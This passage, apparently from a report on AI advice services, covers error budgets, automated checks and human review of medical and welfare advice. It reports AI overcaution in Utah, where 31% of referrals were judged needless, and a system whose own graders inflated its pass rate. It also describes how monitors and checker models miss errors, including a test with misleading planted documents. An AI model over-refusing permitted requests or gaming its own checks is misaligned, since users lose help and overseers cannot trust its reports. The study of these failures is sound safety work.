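Limiting what the system may advise on still leaves open how often it may be wrong on the questions it answers. Under Utah's agreement, Doctronic must report how often doctors agree with its AI, but the agreement sets no minimum rate and no maximum number of harmful renewals. In the first five months, reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Because no pass mark was fixed in advance, officials could treat 91% as a success or as a warning. The slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* report that doctors agreed with the AI as often as with each other. The agreement could have specified this as the standard, and it would have been a sensible one.

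Site reliability engineering, Google's discipline for running large online services, has a standard way to set such limits. Google's *Embracing Risk* explains that a service level objective is a target for how well a service must perform over a period, and the error budget is the amount of failure the target allows. If a service receives 2.5 million requests a day and must handle 99.99% of them successfully, its error budget is 250 failures a day. A fault that causes 50 failures uses 20% of that day's budget.

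The budget settles a recurring argument between developers, who want to release changes quickly, and the engineers responsible for reliability, who want few failures. Once both sides have agreed on a number, developers may release changes while any of the budget remains, and they have their own reason to test more carefully as it runs low. This works only if the monitoring is neutral and the reliability engineers have the authority to stop a release. A budget also helps a team choose between repairs, because the team can estimate how many failures each one would prevent.

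A web server can record a failed request automatically, and the user can usually try again, but seriously wrong advice looks like any other answer in the logs, and the user may act on it. The provider therefore needs experts to review a sample of conversations to estimate how much of its error budget it has used. Google also lets teams loosen a target that is holding back new features. That is reasonable for a video site, but in an advice service the people who would bear the extra errors have no part in the decision. Any loosening should need approval from someone who gains nothing from the release, such as a regulator or an independent clinical lead.

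### A separate budget for serious errors

Google treats some failures as more serious than others. It would quickly fix a contacts application that stopped loading profile pictures, but would consider taking the whole service down if the application showed one user's private contacts to another.

Overall accuracy hides serious errors, as versions A and B of the example line showed, so a team that targets it may accept harmful changes. A model update that corrected 300 misstated opening times but introduced 200 missed emergencies would reduce the total by 100 errors. The team could use a weighted score, with one serious error counting as 50 minor ones, but correcting 50 opening times would then offset a missed emergency. If the team sets a separate limit for serious errors, improvements elsewhere cannot offset them.

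This requires somebody to grade each error. Utah's pilot already grades cases where a doctor and the AI disagree. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page published about three months after launch, reports that Doctronic used an existing medical risk scale and rated none of these cases above "minor-to-moderate risk". The company graded its own cases, so the independent review the state has since started will be a better test.

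For a few hazards, the error budget should be zero. If the system tells a suicidal user that no help is needed, the provider should investigate that case at once, even if the system has used little of its overall error budget for the month. The provider may still expect some such cases, but a zero budget means it treats none of them as routine.

### The target for the example advice line

The ceiling for the example line is the professional's serious error rate of 1%, because anything higher would leave people who would otherwise have seen a professional worse off. The provider sets its target at half that rate, 0.5%, or 250 serious errors in 50,000 conversations a month.

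If the error rate were the same in every group, 50 of those errors would affect people who would otherwise have seen a professional, compared with 100 without the service. The model alone makes 1,000 serious errors a month, so the checks and reviewers have to stop at least 750.

The gap between 0.5% and 1% allows for uncertainty about both the professional's error rate and the service's. The professional's 1% is an estimate, and the true figure might be 0.7%. If experts read 1,000 randomly chosen conversations with the service and find five serious errors, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.2%.

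The target has to apply to each group as well as to the total. If all 250 errors affected the 10,000 people who would have seen a professional, their error rate would be 2.5%, and the service would meet its overall target while making them much worse off. The target also has to be a rate, which the provider uses to recalculate the allowed number of errors each month. If use fell to 25,000 conversations, a fixed allowance of 250 would permit errors in 1% of them.

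This target is arguably too strict for people who would otherwise have done nothing. Their risk is 5%, so even the unimproved model would help them, and each month they wait for it to reach 0.5% means about 450 avoidable serious errors in that group. If the provider can identify these people, there is a good case for opening the service to them first, under a looser limit based on the risk they face without it. That does little to justify giving the same system to people who have a good adviser.

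### What strictness costs

A service can nearly always lower its count of serious errors by answering fewer questions. But the people it turns away still have their problem, and do whatever they would have done without the service. Suppose the example line wants to remove 100 serious errors a month from its record before it adds any checks.

| Conversations turned away | Serious errors removed from the service | Serious errors those people then meet elsewhere | Overall effect |
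|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 typical ones, with a 2% error rate | 100 | 185 | 85 more |
| 500 on a topic with a 20% error rate | 100 | about 19 | about 81 fewer |

The table assumes that people encounter serious errors elsewhere at the baseline rate of 3.7%. The alternatives would probably do worse than that on a hard topic, but turning people away would do harm only if they failed more than 20% of the time. The decision on each topic should rest on comparing the system's error rate with that of the users' real alternative, which a provider can't do if it records only its own errors.

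The benefit of referring people to a professional instead of refusing to answer depends on how many of them see one. If those who do face a 1% risk, and the rest do nothing and face a 5% risk, referral is safer than the model's average answer, which carries a 2% risk, only when more than three quarters of people follow it through. An advice line that refers people to an office with a six-week wait may not reach that share.

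In Utah, *TechTarget* reports, the AI referred 28% of requests to a doctor, and the doctors considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious, or about 87 in every 1,000 requests. The state's AI office called this overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. In Utah it probably is, because a doctor from Doctronic's own telehealth service takes over the case. The same rate would do more harm in a benefits service that refers people to a telephone queue.

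Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told *Fierce Healthcare* that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. This could also approve some requests that needed a doctor. Reviewing doctors already wanted more information in 9% of the cases the AI would have renewed, although a second doctor usually thought this unnecessary. Before making such a change, the company should run the old and new settings on the same past requests and count how many needless and how many necessary referrals the change removes.

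## Automated checks on each answer

To meet its target, the example advice line has to cut its serious errors from 1,000 a month to 250. Automated checks usually come before human review, because checking all 50,000 conversations automatically costs much less than paying people to review them.

A few of these checks can guarantee a property of every answer. If ordinary code compares each dose with a table of maximum doses and blocks anything higher, an excessive dose can't reach the user, however badly the model performs. A second language model told to look for excessive doses will probably find most of them, but it only lowers the error rate. Ferrando (2025) makes the same distinction in *Watchdogs and Oracles* for autonomous systems such as self-driving cars, where a monitoring program can enforce a formally stated rule but a language model's output comes with no formal guarantee. Samani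 and Atkeson conclude that a system needs an independently verified mechanism to prevent errors that matter even when rare, and that without one it can at best keep the risk below a limit.

Such guarantees are narrow. The dose check doesn't assess whether the patient should take the drug at all, and it fails if the table is wrong or if the code doesn't recognise "two of the blue tablets" as a dose. A service can avoid the recognition problem by making the model fill in separate fields for drug, dose and frequency, then building the text from the checked fields.

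### Before the model answers

Screening the user's question can turn away topics outside the service's scope, direct an emergency to the right telephone number and stop attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. Comparing words with a list takes almost no computation, but users often use wording the list doesn't cover, so many services add a language model. *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, the developers' documentation, describes GOV.UK Chat's screens on questions and answers as further calls to a language model, which compares the text with set rules. The model can still misjudge whether the text breaks those rules.

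Screening also turns away people with legitimate questions. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) tested a system that screens both the questions sent to a small language model and the model's answers. It blocked 88% of 200 harmful requests, compared with 69% for the model alone, but it also blocked 10.5% of 200 harmless ones, up from 1.5%. Screening can't detect a danger that the question gives no sign of, so a question from somebody who describes a heart attack as indigestion may well get through.

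Asking the user for missing facts deals with part of that problem. If a grandmother writes only that her grandson lives with her, the model may not mention Guardian's Allowance, but asking about his parents could show that it is relevant. Vague or incomplete questions lowered the quality of answers from Caddy, an AI assistant for advisers at the British charity Citizens Advice. Stanford Justice Innovation lists follow-up questions as a possible remedy. Government Transformation's *GDS reports improved accuracy and user satisfaction in GOV.UK Chat pilots* credits follow-up questions with part of GOV.UK Chat's 88% answer rate on queries within its scope.

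Code can make such questions compulsory, including the questions about bleeding that Utah proposed for blood thinners. This guarantees only that the service asks them. Each extra question also takes time, so some people will give up.

Retrieval then supplies the model with passages from approved sources. In GOV.UK Chat, staff decide which content is acceptable before it enters the search index, according to the British technology department's official record (DSIT, *GOV.UK Chat*). Retrieval mainly prevents errors caused by the model's faulty or outdated memory. In a test by Zhou and colleagues, retrieval raised the score for overlap with the reference answers from 17% to 84%. The test was easy because the search only had to tell the right passage from nine unrelated ones.

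On the NOHARM medical benchmark, Wu and colleagues found that clinical tools that search medical sources had the lowest rates of severe error. Those tools also have carefully written instructions, so retrieval may not fully explain the result.

Even good sources can leave gaps, as Caddy's did for some specialised welfare and debt cases, and an approved page can be wrong. The main drawback is the work of keeping the collection complete and current.

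### Checking the finished answer

Fixed rules need the least computing of any check on a finished answer, and they are the only common checks that can guarantee anything. They suit doses, deadlines, income limits and other matters with a definite right answer. Amazon Pharmacy's MEDIC system, described in *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, suggests directions for taking medicines. If the model extracts the verb "apply" for a tablet and the medication catalogue lists "take", the system makes no suggestion.

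Rules can catch omissions too. If a user is raising a child whose parents have died, a service could require every answer to mention Guardian's Allowance. But the rule works only if the system has recorded the parents' deaths correctly, and a language model usually extracts such facts from the conversation. Experts also have to write each rule and revise it when the law or the medical guidance changes.

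To check the rest of the answer, a service can have a model compare each claim with the retrieved passages and flag any the passages don't support. This could catch a false condition for Guardian's Allowance. The check typically requires at least one more model call per answer.

This check makes fewer mistakes when the checker sees the retrieved passages and reads them together. When Zhou and colleagues withheld the passages from the final check, the share of correct decisions to release or block an answer fell from 96.0% to 69.5%, and the share of answers blocked rose from 5.5% to 34.0%. Some true claims combine facts from several passages, so no single passage supports them. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) reports that false blocks fell from 11% to 6% when the checker read the passages together instead of one at a time.

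A source check will pass a claim that accurately repeats a wrong source. It will also pass an answer that leaves out something vital, because it examines only what the answer contains. If omissions made up the same share of errors on the example line as in NOHARM, more than 80%, a perfect check on claims would still leave more than 800 of the 1,000 errors.

To find omissions, the check has to list what this person needs to know, according to the sources, and look for each item in the answer. The GOV.UK Chat team evaluates factual accuracy and factual completeness separately, according to *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). This matters there because, as the Government Digital Service reports, the chatbot's inaccurate answers often deal with only part of the question.

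### Asking another model, or the same one again

A second model can review the whole answer, including its tone, its reasoning and what it leaves out. Wu and colleagues tested three arrangements on the NOHARM cases, using leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google:

- In self-review, a model revises its own answer.
- In a serial chain, one model revises another's answer.
- In a parallel ensemble, several models answer separately and a further model combines their answers.

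Each reviewer received everything the earlier models had read and written. The teams did not always beat the best single model, and the gains depended on a strong model making the final revision. With the same final model and team size, answers reviewed by a different model scored 2.6 percentage points higher than self-reviewed answers, on a measure that rewards including necessary actions and avoiding harmful ones. The choice of final model made a bigger difference. A service that adds a reviewer should therefore look first for a strong model, and then prefer one from a different developer than the model that wrote the answer.

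An AI model that reviews answers from another model by the same developer can be too lenient. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. A judge tends to mark a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. In one of the datasets, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

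Giving the reviewer information that the first model lacked may help. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) describes a checker for AI-drafted replies to patients. The checker looks up earlier exchanges between local clinicians and patients, then searches the draft for error types on a clinician-vetted list.

An answer that fails a rule should stay rejected even if a model approves it, because otherwise the rule would no longer guarantee anything. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) likewise recommends that a mechanical rejection override a model's approval, "never the reverse".

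Repeated sampling is easier to set up because it needs no second model. The service asks the same model the same question several times and treats disagreement between the answers as a warning. This can expose guesses, but not mistakes the model makes every time. It also multiplies the cost of each answer by the number of samples.

The results are modest. Zhou and colleagues compared repeated answers to find false statements among 400 responses. Given one false and one correct response, their method rated the false one as more suspect about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

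Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed tests in which models answered each hard science question 50 times. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the questions. On those questions its usual answer was right 52% of the time, hardly better than its 48% across all questions. Consistency was a somewhat more useful sign of correctness for weaker models, so a team should test it on its own model before relying on it.

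### When two checks miss the same errors

Suppose the example line's first check catches 60% of the 1,000 serious errors, leaving 400. If a second check also catches 60%, and its misses are independent of the first check's, it stops 240 of those 400 and leaves 160, well within the target of 250. But if the two checks tend to miss the same errors, the second might catch only 30% of what the first missed. Then 280 errors remain, and the line misses its target even though each check on its own would still catch 60% of the 1,000 errors.

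Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula that connects these cases. If the checks miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the result for independent checks, and the second is the amount overlap adds. For two checks that each miss 40%, the formula becomes 0.16 + 0.24ρ.

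| Correlation between the misses | Share of the first check's misses that the second catches | Serious errors left from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 160 |
| 0.26 | 44% | 222 |
| 0.36 | 38% | 246 |
| 0.39 | 37% | 254 |
| 0.50 | 30% | 280 |
| 1 | 0% | 400 |

The three values between 0 and 0.50 come from recent measurements. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false statements, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. The average correlation between errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. The 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). None of these tests involved advice, so the table only illustrates how much correlations of this size would matter.

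Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing models from different families barely changed how often two models accepted the same false statement. With one type of classifier, the rate was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them, and with another it was 8.4% and 8.9%. Differences in accuracy between models outweighed the benefit of mixing families. In the table, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 by changing families removes 24 errors a month. Keeping the example line's correlation at 0.36 but raising the second check's catch rate from 60% to 70% would remove more, leaving about 201 errors.

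The benefit of adding more models of the same sort shrinks quickly. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, which is close to what a source check does. Across 1,000 items, the nine models gave about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. The full panel scored 72.0% and the best single model 71.8%, and on two further datasets the best model beat the panel. People disagreed about many of the items, so some of the models' errors are debatable, but people also disagree about a lot of advice.

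Checks that work in different ways probably miss fewer of the same cases. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found that a rule-based check and a model together missed 1.3% of 560 known bad cases, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Two models together missed 5.2%, against an expected 1.1%. This supports paying for rules before a third or fourth model, wherever the subject allows rules.

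### Measuring the overlap

Suppose experts have confirmed 200 serious errors from the example line, and the team runs both checks on all of them, with these results.

| | Second check catches | Second check misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check catches | 96 | 24 | 120 |
| First check misses | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

Each check catches 60% of the 200 errors when tested alone. But of the 80 errors the first check misses, the second catches only 24, or 30%. Both checks miss the remaining 56, or 280 in 1,000 errors.

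Two hundred known errors are too few to show whether the team met its target of at most 250 errors a month. The true rate behind "24 of 80" could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 41%, which would leave about 240 to 320 errors a month. With 1,000 known errors and the same proportions, the range would narrow to roughly 260 to 300, and the team could be fairly confident that it had missed the target.

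A team that uses three or more checks has to count the errors that get past all of them. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, points out that correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all the models fail at once. On a set of mathematics problems, a standard statistical estimate of how often this happens was about 40% of the true rate.

The known errors should also be ones that experts found by reading random conversations. If the team collected them from the first check's own flags, that check would appear to catch everything. Finding errors by random reading is slow, though, when only 2% of conversations contain one.

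Published collections of mistakes can help a new service start. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) offers 211 distinct mistakes that medical experts have confirmed. But other models made those mistakes in other settings, so the service should replace them with its own as soon as it can. It should also report omissions separately, because two checks that cover only stated claims will miss nearly all omissions.

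### A layered system tested in radiology

*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) measured what each layer added in a simulated hospital department. Six language models read invented patient records and wrote entries such as a summary of who had been told about an urgent finding. Three radiologists had agreed on the right and wrong entries for each of the 48 scenarios. Forty-three scenarios also had a second version that included a misleading document, such as a letter that named the wrong side of the body.

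Every model completed every version under three arrangements, for a total of 1,638 attempts in October 2026. The table shows how many attempts ended with a high-severity error.

| Safeguards | Attempts with a high-severity error | Share of blocks that were justified |
|---|---|---|
| Basic permissions only | 19.4% | no blocks |
| Permissions and 11 fixed rules | 16.7% | 36% |
| Permissions, rules and a model as checker | 13.2% | 32% |

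Together the layers removed about a third of these errors. The evidence that the model checker helped is reasonably good, but the effect of the rules was so uncertain that they may not have helped at all. The choice of model made more difference than either layer. With permissions only, the error rate ranged from 7.3% for the best model to 27.1% for the worst, so a team with a poor model would probably gain more by replacing it than by adding checks.

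The misleading documents show why the remaining errors were hard to stop. The models opened the misleading document in 83% of the relevant attempts, equally often whether or not a serious error followed, and 58% of the seriously wrong statements they wrote in these attempts cited it. The models had read the false information and treated it as true. The rules could confirm that the cited document existed and belonged to the right patient, but couldn't detect that its content was wrong.

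When Eminovic and colleagues replaced the small local checker with Claude Sonnet 5.5 for two of the six models, errors did not fall further. This result seems to conflict with NOHARM, where a strong final reviewer was essential. This may be because NOHARM's reviewers rewrote the answer themselves, while the radiology checker could only block an entry and explain why, leaving the original model to correct it. With only two models and a single run, the comparison doesn't rule out a moderate benefit from a stronger checker.

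The checks also take time. With both layers in place, Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 30 seconds per task instead of 25, and MiniMax M3 averaged 171 instead of 120. These times exclude the checker's own work.

### False alarms and what to do with a flagged answer

About two thirds of the blocks in the radiology test were unnecessary, as usually happens when a check looks for something rare. In the example line, 49,000 conversations a month contain no serious error. If the first check wrongly flags 5% of them, it produces 2,450 false alarms alongside the 600 errors it catches. Fewer than one in five of its 3,050 flags is then a serious error.

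Reducing false alarms can raise the share of correct flags more than catching more errors does. If the check flagged only 1% of sound answers and still caught 600 errors, 55% of its flags would be correct. Fixing a few bad rules may be the easiest way to reduce false alarms. In the radiology test, one rule caused half of the unnecessary blocks when rules were used alone. It rejected any status claim that had no defined check.

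When a check flags an answer, the service can send it back to the model for revision, decline to answer, or escalate the case to a qualified person.

Revision takes little effort, and in the radiology test it kept unnecessary blocks from reducing the number of tasks that the models completed correctly. But it also gives each mistake another chance to pass the check. In 24% of the attempts with at least one justified block, a high-severity error remained at the end, sometimes because the model had removed only the claim that triggered the block and resubmitted the rest. Suppose a check has an independent 60% chance of catching each version of a bad answer, and the model rewrites the answer twice without correcting it. Then 78% of such answers eventually reach the user. For the most serious hazards, a service should therefore allow at most one revision.

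A high pass rate after revision is weak evidence that a system's answers are good. *CareGuardAI* (2026), a system for answering patients' questions, approved 99.5% of its answers to 200 test questions, compared with 39% without one of its components. The system's own graders decided which answers passed, so the increase shows only that more answers satisfied those graders.

Declining to answer, or abstention, stops every error that a check catches. If the example line declined all 3,050 flagged conversations, the people turned away would encounter about 113 serious errors elsewhere, at the baseline rate of 3.7%. This is still a large improvement, since the check stops 600 serious errors.

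If the second check catches 30% of the remaining 400 errors and its false alarms are independent of the first check's, it stops 120 more errors but flags about 2,330 more sound answers. Declining to answer these 2,450 people would expose them to about 91 serious errors elsewhere, so the net reduction is only about 29 errors a month. If a qualified person read the flagged answers instead, the 2,330 people with sound answers could still receive them. At five minutes per answer, this review would take about 200 hours a month for the second check's flags, on top of 250 for the first's.

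## Human review of the advice

The benefit of having a qualified person read the flagged answers depends on whether they can tell good answers from bad ones. In experiments, trained professionals have often accepted wrong advice from AI and ignored correct advice.

### Where a reviewer can stand

A person can check an AI advice system at several points, which differ in the time, information and authority they require. The hours in the table are for the example advice line, based on assumed times of five minutes to check an answer and ten minutes to follow a live conversation or work out an answer unaided.

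| What the person does | Hours a month | What the person needs to see | What the person needs the power to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every answer | 4,167 | The whole conversation and the sources | Edit or reject the answer before the user sees it |
| Reviews flagged answers | 254 | The same, plus the reason for the flag | Release the answer, correct it or take over the case |
| Watches conversations live | 8,333 | Each message as it appears | Interrupt at once |
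| Audits 1,000 conversations afterwards | 83 | The conversation and, ideally, what the user did next | Contact the user, and change or stop the service |
| Decides first, then sees the AI's view | 8,333 | The user's facts, but not yet the AI's answer | Make the decision or call in a colleague |

If each reviewer works 140 hours a month, approving every answer would take about 30 full-time reviewers, while reading only the flagged ones would take two. A person watching live can step in before the user acts, as supervising doctors could in a study of AMIE, Google's medical chatbot. But a live reviewer has little time to look anything up, and few services could afford live review beyond a small trial.

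An audit comes too late to help the person who received the advice, unless the service can contact them. But it is the cheapest way to find errors that the automated checks miss, and it shows whether the service is improving. The Government Digital Service scores GOV.UK Chat's answers using subject experts and automated tools, and reports that accuracy rose from 76% at its earliest benchmark to 90%.

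Reviewers also need enough information. A reviewer who sees only the draft answer can correct a misstated rule, but can't know that the user mentioned chest pain three messages earlier. Reviewers who can approve or reject an answer but can't question the user can't fill in missing facts.

### Approving every answer at Citizens Advice

Caddy, the assistant for advisers at Citizens Advice, is an example of full approval outside medicine. Before Caddy, a trainee with a difficult case would message a supervisor, who worked out what to do. Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* describes the new routine. The trainee asks Caddy, which drafts an answer with links to its sources. A supervisor reads the draft, adds any comments, and approves or rejects it. The trainee then explains the answer to the client. If the supervisor rejects the draft, the trainee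 sees only the supervisor's comments, according to *Introducing Caddy*.

The supervisor also provides the legal authority to give advice. Organisations need accreditation to give immigration advice in Britain. *Building Caddy* (2025), by SCVO, the membership body for Scottish charities, reports that Caddy meets this requirement because a supervisor at an accredited organisation validates every response, so the AI doesn't itself give advice.

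In a pilot lasting four to six weeks at six local offices, supervisors approved 80% of the drafts, and the time to answer a question fell from ten minutes to four. *Caddy*, the British government's summary of a randomised trial, gives the same approval rate and about the same answer time. It adds that advisers with Caddy were twice as likely to report confidence in their advice and 1.5 times as likely to resolve the client's problem.

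These results are encouraging about speed, but they don't show how accurate the advice was. A supervisor can approve a wrong answer, or reject a correct one because it is badly worded, so the 80% approval rate is not an accuracy rate, although Stanford Law School treats it as one. To measure accuracy, Citizens Advice would need other experts to grade a sample of the answers without knowing the supervisors' decisions, and the summary figures don't include results from any such grading.

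Supervisors also became a bottleneck. Some advisers wanted to approve low-risk answers themselves, and the team began to explore this for experienced staff. It also planned a bank of vetted answers that advisers could use without review. Such a bank would prevent misstated rules, but advisers could still give a client an answer that didn't apply, such as an accurate answer about Guardian's Allowance for someone whose grandson's parents are both alive.

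By 2026 more than 40 offices were using Caddy. *Building better frontline services* (2026) describes answers being sent for human checks "when needed", which suggests that supervisors no longer see every answer. The same page reports a 90% approval rating from advisers, but this measures how much they like the tool, so it isn't comparable with the 80% of drafts that supervisors approved.

### Accepting wrong advice

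Supervisors who see mostly good drafts may start to check them less carefully. This tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough is called automation bias.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate a language model's output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with the option of consulting recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for doctors given error-free recommendations. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the gap came entirely from the three cases with flawed recommendations,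 scores on those cases were about 28 points lower.

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. Because both groups had AI advice, the trial compares bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice, so part of the gap may reflect the loss of useful help. The result still matters for a service that relies on trained reviewers, because 20 hours of training did not fully protect the doctors from the errors.

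Wrong AI advice can mislead experienced reviewers too. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they said came from an AI. The suggestions were right for the first ten images, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers simulated the AI and chose its error rate, so these figures don't predict how often a real tool would mislead a radiologist. They do suggest that hiring senior reviewers would reduce errors but still leave many.

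Other results are milder. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, first alone and then with AI advice. They switched from a correct judgement to the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, and corrected their own mistake in only 29. The 560 include many assessments where the AI was right or agreed with the expert, so 7% understates how persuasive a wrong suggestion is. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it was associated with larger errors. A service that tracks only how often its reviewers are wrong could therefore miss the larger errors they make when rushed.

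A warning beside the answer may help reviewers decide what to check more carefully. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 doctors and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a score and a traffic light for each case, with the light based on ratings from three models from different families. Doctors with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the true benefit could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points.

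This use of automated checks is promising because it directs a reviewer's attention but leaves the decision to the reviewer. However, the trial tested both cues together, so the traffic light may not explain all of the improvement. Planted errors may also be easier for other models to detect than natural ones. Where models make the same mistake, the light would turn green beside a wrong answer and could make the reviewer less careful.

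### Ignoring good advice

The Kenyan trial of AI Consult shows the opposite failure. In the review of 1,000 red alerts described earlier, Agweyu and colleagues' expert panel judged 91.8% of the tool's outputs sound, 4.0% neutral and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

Yet the panel judged 716 of the clinicians' decisions (71.6%) unjustified. At least 634 of them involved sound advice, even if every unsafe or neutral output led to an unjustified decision.

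Ignoring the advice accounts for only some of the unjustified decisions. Clinicians ignored it in 232 cases and followed it fully in 195. Even if all of those decisions were unjustified, at least 289 other unjustified decisions must have come from clinicians who followed only part of the advice. The true number is probably higher, because following sound advice in full would seldom be unjustified. A clinician who changes the drug but skips the recommended test looks cooperative in the usage statistics, even though the test may have been the important part of the advice.

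The panel's verdict has limits. Clinicians were free to disregard the tool, and some may have had good reasons that weren't recorded, such as a patient who couldn't pay for a test. A service could learn more by requiring clinicians to give a short reason whenever they dismiss a red alert. The review also covered only cases where the tool had raised a serious warning, so it can't show how often a green light falsely reassured clinicians.

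Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern among American doctors in a randomised study using the NOHARM cases. Each of 101 generalist physicians wrote management plans for six cases: two with conventional resources, two with a chat assistant running GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The plans scored higher when the physicians had access to AI, but still lower than those of many models working alone.

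Many of the physicians barely used the assistant. Those who consulted it sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and those who sent more messages did no better. The transcripts contained many appropriate recommendations that the physicians left out of their plans. If the physicians had added everything the assistant recommended, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and the assistant's recommendations alone.

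So the physicians and the model had different strengths, and the physicians' final selection lost some of what the model did well. The size of that loss is less certain, because the scoring rewards complete plans and a busy physician may leave out routine counselling that a model lists in full. The cases were also puzzling requests for specialist advice, where help benefits a generalist more than it would in an ordinary visit. Even so, a service could try presenting the AI's recommendations as separate items for the reviewer to accept or decline, so that any omission is deliberate.

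A manager might respond to the Kenyan results by telling staff to trust the AI more, or to the Pakistani trial by telling them to trust it less. Either instruction could fail, because a person can lose accuracy by following the AI in the wrong cases as well as by following it too often or too seldom. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) sets this out formally, defining reliance as how often a person follows the AI when the two disagree.

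Suppose 20 of 100 answers are bad, and two reviewers each reject 20. The first rejects all the bad answers, while the second rejects answers at random and catches about four bad ones. Both have an override rate of 20%. If the second reviewer were told to reject more answers, they would catch a few more errors but also block many sound answers. That reviewer needs better information or more time, or should be assigned other work.

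### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers who first form their own view can compare it with the AI's answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology answered each question alone. CORA, an assistant that searches medical sources, then showed them an answer with citations, and they could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 of their own errors and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

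Having the physician decide first also lets researchers measure separately how often reviewers reject correct advice and how often they accept wrong advice. The physician adopted CORA's answer in 64.3% of the cases where the physician was wrong and CORA was right, and rejected its answer in 64.6% of the cases where the physician was right and CORA was wrong.

Physicians adopted correct advice 76.9% of the time when they thought at least one citation supported it, and 34% of the time when they thought none did. But their resistance to wrong advice fell from 92% without apparent support to 34.8% with it. These last two figures are imprecise because they rest on only 25 and 23 decisions. Still, source links can make a wrong answer more convincing to a reviewer who checks them, so a service should teach reviewers to ask whether a source applies to the particular user as well as whether it matches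 the answer.

Whether doctors see the AI's opinion before or after forming their own may matter less than it seems. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that tested both orders. Both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but doctors working with the AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

The hybrid confirmation tree changes the procedure further, by never asking people to judge the AI's advice. A person and an AI decide independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has also not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give a formula for its accuracy when all errors are independent. If each person is right with probability *h* and the AI with probability *a*, the tree is right with probability:

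*ha* + *h*²(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 − *h*)

The three terms are the probabilities that the first person and the AI are both right, that only the person is right and the tiebreaker agrees, and that only the AI is right and the tiebreaker agrees. If the first person, the AI and the tiebreaker are each right 80% of the time, the result is 0.64 + 0.128 + 0.128, or 89.6%.

Real errors overlap, so Berger and colleagues also calculated how the tree would have performed on ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos and predicting rearrests. In the usual arrangement, a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. The tree did better than this on all ten datasets, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. It needed a tiebreaker in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

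The tree helped because people seldom changed their minds when the AI disagreed with them. When the AI was right, they adopted its answer in only 34% of these cases, while an independent tiebreaker sided with it in 71%. But when the AI was wrong, the tiebreaker rejected its answer only 47% of the time, while people who had seen the advice kept their own view 80% of the time. People and the AI tended to find the same cases hard.

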